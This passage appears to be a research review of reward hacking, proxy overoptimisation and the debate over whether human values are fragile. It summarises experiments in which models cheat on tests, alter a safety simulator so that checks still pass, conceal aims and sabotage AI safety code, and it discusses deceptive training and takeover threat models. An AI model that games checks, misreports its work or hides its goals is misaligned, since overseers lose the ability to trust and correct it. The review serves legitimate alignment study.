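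The explanation is geometric. Every policy an agent could follow corresponds to a point in a region with flat sides, and any reward is a direction across that region. Optimising an imperfect reward is like trying to walk north across a fenced field with a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. At first, each metre takes the walker half a metre north. When they reach a fence running from north-west to south-east, sliding along it to the south-east still takes them about 0.26 metres per metre in the compass direction, so they continue, even though each metre now takes them about 0.71 metres south. The closer the compass is to north, the less likely this is to happen.

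Under the stopping rule, designers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ should stop when the proxy increases at less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate per unit of movement. For 60 degrees the threshold is 0.87, so the walker stops at the fence. The walker would also stop at a fence running due north, where the rate is 0.5, even though north is the right direction. The rule is this cautious because the compass could be wrong in the opposite direction.

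Used this way, early stopping prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. If the real angle is larger than the designers' bound, the rule may give no protection. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find the breaking point in advance, but Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from occasional expert judgements. It is hard to know whether such an estimate would hold for behaviour the experts have never seen.

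### Proxies that work only under familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they know. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by calling a proxy correlated if it correlates positively with true reward in the situations that some starting policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with lower true reward than under the starting policy. For example, average speed is a correlated proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. The correlation breaks down if an agent blocks the on-ramps, because traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait.

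The experiments covered five tasks, including versions of Pan's traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. The table gives the true reward in each, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
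| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the starting one every time. With an added penalty for departing from the starting policy, training improved on it in each case. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the improvement was about 85 per cent of that achieved by training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it was 21 per cent.

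One difference between the best penalties and the usual KL penalty was that, outside the chatbot task, the best ones compared the situations the agent and the starting policy end up in, instead of the actions they choose. For example, an agent that always gives slightly too little insulin chooses almost the same actions as the starting policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

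Most of them also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of its logarithm. This penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence but about 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that true reward must have improved if the proxy's gain is large enough relative to this divergence. The required gain is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and true reward, so a weaker correlation requires a larger gain. The factor is 0.14 when r is 0.99 and 0.87 when r is 0.5. If designers can measure true reward for the starting policy's behaviour, they can estimate r from that behaviour, which is much easier than judging behaviour nobody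 has seen.

### Selecting answers after training

Overoptimisation can also happen after training, through best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out conditions under which selecting too strongly on an imperfect score must eventually make the results worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of the chosen answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. When the researchers lowered the scores of unfamiliar-looking answers, accuracy kept rising.

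The same can happen with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The models choose among several candidate actions using an imperfect predictor of the results. In one group of safety tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 cut the share of tasks completed safely from 82 to 70 per cent. The researchers picked out that group because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, while a perfect predictor would have raised it to 49.8. On average, the predictor's errors removed about half the benefit of selection, but selection still helped.

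*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a fixed check can also become less reliable as models improve, because stronger models more often produce wrong answers that pass it. Adding more AI judges can make the problem worse if they tend to miss the same errors. The paper recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever developers change the model.

### Cheating in frontier models

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have no true reward to plot. They and outside evaluators such as METR look for reward hacking by examining what the models did. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the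 whole scoring program.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined whether learning to cheat leads a model to other bad behaviour. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end a test program early with a signal that meant success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and conceal its aims, although nobody had trained it to do either. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

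These results show that a flaw in a narrow objective can affect behaviour far outside the task. They do not show how often released models behave this way, because the researchers had made cheating unusually likely. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but its other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

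### How much the repairs prove

The fragility argument holds only if optimising a flawed objective destroys nearly everything of value and people cannot repair the damage. These experiments support a weaker claim. Optimising a flawed proxy often lowers true reward, sometimes far below its starting level, but many proxies cause no fall. The tasks were also narrow, and the researchers could always go back to the starting policy. Marklund and colleagues describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign, and note that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. For example, a designer who sees cars waiting on a ramp can reward short commutes instead of high speeds.

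The researchers had the true reward to guide them in these successful repairs, which makes the results less reassuring. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and Coste and colleagues chose their KL penalties by the final gold score. Developers without such a score would have to guess the strength, and could not use the proxy to detect a wrong guess. Laidlaw's better penalties did work over a wider range of strengths than the usual ones, so a reasonable guess is more likely to succeed with them.

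Marklund and colleagues expect repairs to become harder as systems become more capable, because more capable systems have a wider range of strategies, including more extreme ways to score well. The sudden falls in Pan's experiments are some evidence for this, since the smaller networks behaved acceptably but the larger ones found a new strategy and did not. But none of the agents in these simulations could resist correction, so the experiments cannot show what would happen if a system found such a strategy and people could not switch it off.

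## How accurate a specification would have to be (2022 to 2026)

If people could not correct an AI system after deploying it, its objective would have to be good enough beforehand. Theoretical results differ on whether it would have to be perfect or could contain errors, depending mainly on what counts as failure and how hard the system optimises.

### Proxies that can never mislead

The strictest standard is that a higher proxy score must never come with lower true utility. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised this standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with randomness. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either function does not count as an opposite ranking.

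In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, because the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

This holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Suppose it can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and true utility. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on true utility, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

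Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an AI can choose from all policies and true utility varies between them, an unhackable proxy must either rank the policies exactly as true utility does or give them all the same score. The reason is geometric, as with the walker whose compass points away from north. If the compass is off by even one degree, a step almost due east can be slightly north by the compass but actually take the walker slightly south.

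Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because those policies still include small variations in every direction. Considering only a finite list of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently has a useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. The claim fails, for example, when the list has only two policies, because a proxy can only rank them as true utility does, reverse that order or rank them equally. None of these proxies is useful, harmless and different from true utility. The result holds if the policies differ in more than one direction.

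The same paper extends the impossibility result to an AI that has the right objective but an imperfect model of its environment. Such an AI may predict that one policy will do better than another when it would actually do worse. Among large sets of policies, these reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly. Even when the set of policies is finite, a useful model without reversals may not exist.

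Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be. Under this definition, a tiny loss makes a proxy hackable just as a disaster does. A proxy can also be hackable because it underrates an excellent policy that the AI is very unlikely to find, such as a way to solve climate change when the AI is learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice. But the proxy alone gives its designers no guarantee, so they have to restrict the AI's policies or limit how hard it optimises.

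### From any loss to extinction

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They study a weak version, which does not specify how much optimisation this would take or whether anyone could build an optimiser that powerful. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

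The argument they analyse has four steps:

1. People cannot specify their values exactly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. People depend on that environment, so enough disruption would kill them.
4. Restrictions would not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. It could persuade people to act for it, build other machines, disable the restrictions or find a method nobody had foreseen.

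Kovarik and colleagues compare testing this argument to settling a dispute about a rocket. Bob thinks Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the dispute. Similarly, a model of the extinction argument must let the AI dismantle almost anything and find ways around restrictions, include an outcome that represents extinction, and avoid treating human concepts as basic building blocks. Its designers must also have tried to make it reasonably realistic.

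Most models in this field fail quickly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, for example, well-being is a number, so nobody has to define it. The railway controller can set two switches but cannot build a second controller.

Adding the missing features makes a model more complicated, but a rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for experts to find the best strategies. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model can meet both requirements. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the risk is real.

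This is a good reason not to treat a simple model as a test of the whole argument. Such a model may produce no catastrophe just because it leaves out the means for one, or may produce a catastrophe because its assumptions already include it. Simple models can still test individual steps, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the problem this way.

### One wrong value among a million

Cross and colleagues study one such step. They suppose training guarantees that an AI's values are close to human values, then ask whether the AI could still bring about the worst outcome.

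They call the AI's values η-catastrophic if average true utility ends at or below a level η as the AI's optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting distribution and whichever optimiser the AI uses. The values are "catastrophic" if true utility ends at the lowest level available. This is a technical label, since the worst available outcome might be quite good.

The first setting has a finite number of states, and training limits the share of them that the AI values wrongly. The railway junction has two switches and therefore four states. The controller wrongly values only the collision, so its error rate is 25 per cent. A guarantee that allows this rate would not rule out this controller, and any stricter guarantee would allow no errors at all.

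Each extra switch doubles the number of states:

| Switches | States | Error rate with one wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |

With 20 switches, the guaranteed error rate must be below about one in a million to exclude every catastrophic set of values. A computer could check a million settings for collisions but could not check 10¹⁸.

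The theorem assumes that people rate no state as perfect, so a mistaken 1.0 beats everything else. If 100,000 of the million states deserve a 1.0, a catastrophic AI must undervalue all of them and overvalue the worst state, which requires an error rate of about 9.5 per cent. But a lower error rate does not make the AI safe. If it rates the 100,000 perfect states correctly but also gives a collision a 1.0, it might still choose the collision. Its values fall outside the definition of catastrophic only because some optimisers would choose a perfect state instead.

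Writing down the right values would not be enough to meet these standards, because the AI also has to learn them. Maier and colleagues point out that training leaves errors even when the objective is perfect. The network may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution.

### Errors that tests rarely find

In the second setting, states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. Both true utility and the AI's values lie between 0 and 1 and vary without jumps. Testers sample states at random, and the AI passes if the probability that its values are wrong by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic set of values can pass however small α and β are.

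Their construction adds a thin spike to true utility. Suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, testers sample evenly, the tolerance is 0.1 and β is one in 1,000. The construction then has four steps:

1. Start with true utility, replacing every value above 0.95 with 0.95 and every value below 0.05 with 0.05. These changes are within the tolerance.
2. At a state with a true utility of 0, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
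3. Somewhere else, add a narrow spike that falls to 0, so that the values still cover the whole scale.
4. Make each spike less than 0.0005 wide, so that fewer than one test in 1,000 lands on either of them.

The worst state now has the highest score, and a powerful enough optimiser will find it. Testing the worst state would rule out this exact construction, but a state right next to it could be given a wrongly high score instead.

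In a world with many dimensions, a specification can be wrong across a wide region without the error being noticed. A region half as wide as the whole space in each of 20 dimensions fills only about a millionth of it, so random tests could easily miss the bad judgements there, and a weak optimiser could miss them too.

### The right attributes with the wrong weights

In the third setting, the AI has a tradeoff proxy, which includes every attribute, and the AI always prefers more of each. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals.

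The AI will not waste resources, so it will end up in an efficient state, where it cannot improve one attribute without reducing another. But in one efficient state, it serves as many meals as possible and ignores satisfaction. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some efficient state has a true utility of η or less.

How easily this happens depends on the available tradeoffs. Suppose true utility is (meals + 0.1) × (satisfaction + 0.1), where both range from 0 to 10, and the AI maximises a weighted sum of the two. On a straight frontier, meals and satisfaction always add up to 10. On a curved frontier, their squares add up to 100, so each extra meal reduces satisfaction by more than the last.

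| Weight on meals, if satisfaction has a weight of 1 | Share of the best true utility, straight frontier | Share of the best true utility, curved frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% |

On the straight frontier, even a slight preference for meals leads the AI to eliminate satisfaction. Moderate errors do little damage on the curved frontier because the AI stops earlier, when further meals would take away too much satisfaction. The theorem still applies there, but the proxy must be much further from true utility to do the same harm.

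A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst state only if that state is efficient. Cross and colleagues give a diamond-shaped set of possibilities as an example, though they consider such shapes unnatural. If the AI can maximise every attribute at once, no tradeoff proxy does harm.

### Possible errors and likely ones

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove catastrophic proxies exist but do not prove that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the training guarantee is strong. To calculate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy.

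If errors are random, the likely result can be better than the worst possible one. Suppose the best of the million railway settings is worth 0.9. The AI has wrong values for ten settings picked at random, and each wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them is above 0.9, in which case the AI chooses a wrongly valued setting that is, on average, no better than a random one. This is a severe failure for an error rate of one in 100,000, but the chosen setting is rarely the worst possible one.

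Real errors are not random, and some have ordinary causes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that rewards a useful step as if it were the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, but the AI then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 1 point per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it gives 50 points for each step spent at an intermediate stage. Although this mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the real one, the AI earns far more by staying at that stage, so it never reaches the goal.

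### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about true utility an objective must contain for a highly capable AI to perform acceptably on average, rather than looking for a particular bad proxy. Their result applies to objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and that designers finalise before the AI learns about its environment.

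They begin with two kinds of ignorance, about the world and about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network has both. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best average result without any knowledge of either kind is the contemporary value, which they think of as the situation before anyone deploys an AI.

Suppose a superintelligent robot understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective. In Marklund and colleagues' model, its competence makes it dangerous, because it might rearrange the world into something that people would find worthless. The primordial value is the best average result from an objective unrelated to human preferences. They expect it to be far below the contemporary value, so they place the threshold for catastrophe between the two.

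They give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and how many safety simulations the software passes. Most power cuts happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the AI makes those systems less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores look good, but the risk of a huge blackout rises.

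The last quantity is attainability, the highest probability with which a fully informed AI could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Any future outcome specified in detail has very low attainability, because it depends on many things outside the AI's control.

Let t be the safety threshold, b the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and a the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about true utility:

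(1/a) × [t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.33 bits. If a is one in a billion, the total is about 2.3 billion bits. The other rows give the total for different inputs.

| Threshold t | Baseline b | Attainability a | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a billion | 5.6 billion bits |
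| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a billion | 740 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 210 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 bits |

Making the baseline 100 times smaller only slightly more than doubles the requirement, but making attainability 1,000 times smaller multiplies the requirement by 1,000. For example, an AI might face any one of 1,000 menus of outcomes, with no outcome on more than one menu. Designers who must write the objective without knowing which menu the AI will face need separate information about each, because knowing what is good on one menu doesn't help them with the others.

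The 2.3 billion bits amount to about 290 megabytes. A yes-or-no comparison provides at most one bit, so designers would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons to supply that much information. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on about 90,000 comparisons. Written text can convey information much faster, so supplying 290 megabytes is not obviously infeasible.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure, suggesting that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the part of the formula in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify an acceptable outcome, which may take much less information than describing one in full. The larger figure requires acceptable outcomes to be extremely rare. With t = 0.5, b would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion for the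 bracketed part to reach a terabyte.

### What the independence assumption does

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good gives no information about any other. Real values are not like this, since a good future is still good if one leaf falls a second later. The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are possible gives no information about which are good.

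Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The same formula applies, with the attainability of a group in place of that of a single outcome.

This can make a large difference or none. Suppose each outcome has an attainability of one in a billion and each group contains a million outcomes. If the AI could reach each outcome in a group in a different environment, the group's attainability is one in 1,000 and the requirement falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. If the AI can reach either all of them or none in any given environment, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the requirement stays at 2.3 billion bits. Marklund and colleagues think that similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable, which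 is closer to the second case.

That is less convincing for broad groups. A capable AI could keep a grid running in most environments, so "the grid keeps running" is highly attainable. But this group includes futures in which the AI has disabled the safety systems, so the futures in it differ in value. The size of the bound depends on whether there are groups narrow enough to have one value and broad enough for the AI to reach reliably. Even if there are, the theorem would not account for anything people could learn about one group from another. Someone who knows that suffering is bad in one future can judge many other futures. Marklund and colleagues leave more general kinds of learning to future work.

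Designers also need fewer bits if they can see the menu before writing the objective. In the example with 1,000 menus, they need about 2.3 bits instead of about 2,300. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI should keep learning what people want as it works, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The designers must then be able to judge the outcomes on the menu, which is the difficulty Armstrong raised. Kovarik and colleagues add that the updating process can itself become a target of optimisation, since an AI that learns continually from human feedback may in effect maximise human approval over the long term.

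### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues also proved that a very poor proxy can be useful if the AI optimises it gently. The AI starts by choosing at random among the best policies available without any knowledge. It then optimises the proxy by the Boltzmann rule, where λ is the strength of optimisation.

The "Goldilocks' Law" applies if there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. However low the limit on information, some proxy within it then gives a better average result than the starting policies when optimised at some strength λ above zero.

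The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so it cancels out on average under very light optimisation. The true part consistently favours better policies, so the initial rate of improvement is that fraction multiplied by the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

The gain can be tiny. Suppose two starting policies have true utilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy contains a tenth of the true reward. The variance in true utility is 0.01, so average true utility at first rises by about 0.001 for each unit of λ. At λ = 0.1, it has risen from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

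Like the theorems about catastrophic proxies, this is an existence result. It guarantees that a suitable proxy and optimisation strength exist, but doesn't give designers a way to find them. A proxy that tends to favour worse policies would do harm from the start. The key step in the proof works for any fixed starting mix of policies, including one based on a trained model. Developers who start from a useful model already have some of the value they want, so they can optimise less.

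## Whether models that understand human values escape the problem (2019 to 2026)

A proof that bad proxies exist does not show whether training will produce one. In Yudkowsky's main example from 2009, the objective omits an entire value, the dislike of repetition. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing and judgements, and some researchers argue that values learned this way will contain only small errors, which may do little harm.

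### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, first questioned the fragility thesis in a 2019 post. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compared human values to human faces. A face without a nose does not look like a normal face, so by the standard of the 2009 argument faces are fragile too. But image models don't leave out noses, and almost none of the computer-generated portraits on the website This Person Does Not Exist look anatomically odd. An adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a model that learns from many examples tends to make smaller mistakes.

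Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a point. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall within that region, a future it controls should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by somebody else. Pessimists therefore need to show that the AI's values will be too far from ours, but the acceptable distance is unknown.

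She expects the distance to be small if training works as intended. People also learn many of their values from examples, and developers could make a model's training more accurate than human upbringing. She makes an exception for a model that hides different goals during training, because those goals could be almost anything.

Grace could not think of a disastrous utility function that was close enough to a human one to result from extensive training. The proxy that rewards an AI for waiting at an intermediate stage is a partial answer. Its error is only a twentieth of the real reward, yet the AI never reaches the goal. But this is a toy problem, and designers would soon notice that the AI had stopped making progress.

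### The highest-scoring face

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that generated portraits are the wrong test, because an AI that optimises for human values searches for the future that scores highest. The equivalent test for faces is to search for the image that a model rates as most face-like and see whether it looks human.

Grace's defenders answered that nobody uses image generators this way. A generator turns random numbers into pictures that resemble its training images. One defender set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face. But the most probable image is not the one with the highest score. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a way to recognise excellence, and a model that produces typical essays may not provide one.

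It is fairly well known that classifiers often fail Soares's test, but not always. If a program freely adjusts an image's pixels to raise an ordinary classifier's score, it usually produces noise and fine repeating patterns. With extra rules that keep the image natural-looking, the result may be a distorted animal with several faces and too many eyes. If the classifier has been trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes, maximising its score often gives a recognisable picture.

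Brains have a similar weakness, at least at the level of single cells. Neuroscientists searched for images that would excite face-selective neurons in monkeys, and found some that did so about as well as real faces. People could easily tell these images from faces. The monkeys might have been able to as well, since a monkey's judgement does not depend on one neuron.

The face comparison is good evidence about systems that imitate but weak evidence about systems that maximise a learned score. A planner could fall between the two by combining a model of realistic futures with a judge that steers it towards good ones, much as developers steer image generators towards a requested subject. Giving the judge more influence tends to produce plans that score higher but are less realistic. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces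 if a classifier steered it towards them. Keeping plans realistic could also rule out many of the best futures, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

### What changes, and how the future is steered

Alex Turner, reviewing the debate over Grace's 2019 post, thought that people were talking past each other. They treated fragility as a yes-or-no question, when it is a measure of how sensitive the value of the outcome is to changes in the starting point. That sensitivity depends on what changes and on how the future is then steered. The same flawed picture of human values could be disastrous in a maximiser and fairly harmless in a quantilizer. Someone who expects one maximiser to take over quickly will therefore call value fragile, while someone who expects many limited systems under human correction will not, even if they agree about the size of the error.

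The alignment researcher John Wentworth wanted to separate the question from such forecasts by asking which measure of distance makes value fragile. Two goals may be close together in human concepts and far apart in the concepts an AI has learned. In the discussion of Turner's review, he suggested looking at how quickly true utility falls in each direction away from the best outcome. Suppose that near the best outcome

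true utility = 100 − 0.01a² − 50b²,

where a and b are how far the world is from ideal in two respects. A shift of 1 in a costs a hundredth of a point, while the same shift in b costs 50. A slightly wrong AI is dangerous if it can move the world along b and its errors give it a reason to. Another commenter replied that machine learning is good at finding out which differences matter. Simple hand-written rules for recognising speech or images were fragile as well, and learned ones work.

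Grace questions the assumption that advanced AI systems will be maximisers. She describes a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so. She argues that if systems closer to pure maximisers tend to cause damage when their users specify a goal imperfectly, customers will have a reason to prefer milder systems. This argument is reasonable for harms that fall on the buyer but, as she acknowledges, weaker for harms that fall on others. The cheating that METR found in OpenAI's o3 also suggests that training can lead systems to look for strange ways to reach a goal well before they resemble pure maximisers.

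### Language models as judges of outcomes

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally typed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. His argument was about the problem of specifying a function that developers can consult for the value of any outcome. He did not accuse the researchers of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

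Someone may understand human values and still lie about them or refuse to answer, so understanding alone does not provide such a function. But developers can describe an outcome to a language model and read its evaluation. Barnett thought these evaluations were approaching the quality of an ordinary person's and would soon cover more than text. Getting an AI to pursue the outcomes the function rates highly would remain a separate problem.

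Barnett found support in MIRI's own writing. In a 2017 talk, Soares retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice who floods the workshop, and said the first difficulty was that the objective left out other things the apprentice cared about. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes the judgements that "you would make", and Barnett took this to mean that matching an ordinary person's judgement would be enough.

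Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficult part was shaping what an AI prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it determines how much has to be put into those preferences correctly. He repeated the point in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024.

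As a possible link between the two positions, one participant suggested that if a model already contains a good account of human values, a programmer can refer to it with a very short instruction to call the model and ask what is good. Barnett thought this was a fair summary of his view. A critic answered that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. A supporter replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow the AI's reasoning at full speed.

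The short instruction does weaken the argument from complexity. In the example based on Marklund and colleagues' theorem, a safe objective needed about 290 megabytes of information about true utility. A short program that calls a large model can use whatever the model has learned, and developers train these models on far more than 290 megabytes of text. Storage is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. The information still has to be correct for the outcomes the AI considers, and the AI still has to act on it.

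### Why motives may be harder to train than beliefs

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that contact with reality corrects a system's beliefs but not its preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes elsewhere, so training for general ability tends to improve its reasoning. The same training may not make a system care more about human welfare, because caring less need not make it any worse at chemistry.

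A commenter objected that developers choose which behaviour to reward in training, so if half the training examples test whether the model behaves well, a model with bad preferences will be penalised just as surely as one with false beliefs. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that doing what its trainers want will eventually let it calculate more of them. This AI behaves perfectly in training, so penalising bad behaviour cannot distinguish it from an AI that shares the trainers' goal.

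This shows that good behaviour in training does not prove good motives, but not that training usually produces the pi-calculating kind. One critic asked what evidence could justify saying that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them, since training can change its behaviour. Predicting preferences is easier to distinguish from having them when a model's behaviour contradicts its stated judgement. METR reported that models which had cheated on a task would disavow the cheating when asked, so they had not simply failed to understand what users wanted.

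Vojta Kovarik, who co-wrote the paper on extinction-level Goodhart's law, took a position between the two. He thinks language models do care about people's preferences, and that what matters is how robustly they do. A model might also care about other things, generalise wrongly, or behave well only until somebody connects it to a system that works independently for a long time.

### Making the judge a target

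If developers solve the problem of motives and build an AI that reliably pursues the futures a language model rates highest, the model's judgement still has to be right about whichever futures the AI's search finds. Barnett's evidence comes from outcomes that people thought to ask about, which may not include those futures.

Soares doubts that ordinary people could name something safe for a superintelligence to maximise, so he thinks a model that matches their judgement would not be enough. He thinks careful people could do it indirectly, for example by specifying a process of reflection. But giving the AI a model's imitation of that process as its goal could go badly, because small flaws in how the model reflects might grow into large differences in its conclusions. Barnett considers this standard unreasonable and stricter than the one MIRI's early essays implied.

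In the experiments with reward models and AI judges, hard optimisation often exploited the judge's mistakes. This is evidence against treating human-level judgement as safe to maximise, but it does not establish how quickly a much better judge would fail.

How developers use the judge also matters. A judge that only rejects bad plans is under little optimisation pressure if the plans come from a system that never trained against it. If the planner learns from each rejection, it may learn to produce plans that the judge wrongly accepts, as in Armstrong's example of the inspectors.

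### Slightly different people

If slightly wrong values are so dangerous in an AI, another person's values should be dangerous too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored this consequence in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). In its general form, value fragility means that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very hard for one will be worth little to the other. Their values may agree in familiar cases, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where they may diverge. If they do, the second agent should expect the best possible future for the first to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

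This argument applies to humans as well as AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of a universe that repeats one blissful experience, or of people living inside machines that simulate perfect lives. Yudkowsky thinks both futures would lose almost everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about many things with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. The argument could even give people reason to oppose their future selves, since reading a book may change their values.

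Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many people, given such power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. A defender of the fragility argument could say that human values would converge after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly justified. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of when two sets of values stop agreeing. If agreement survives between people, it may also survive between people and some kinds of AI.

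In another essay later that year, he listed cases in which the fragility claim does not hold. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe full of them. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering may be content with any lifeless future. And if one agent cares even a little about what another agent wants, it may set aside enough resources to give the other a good outcome.

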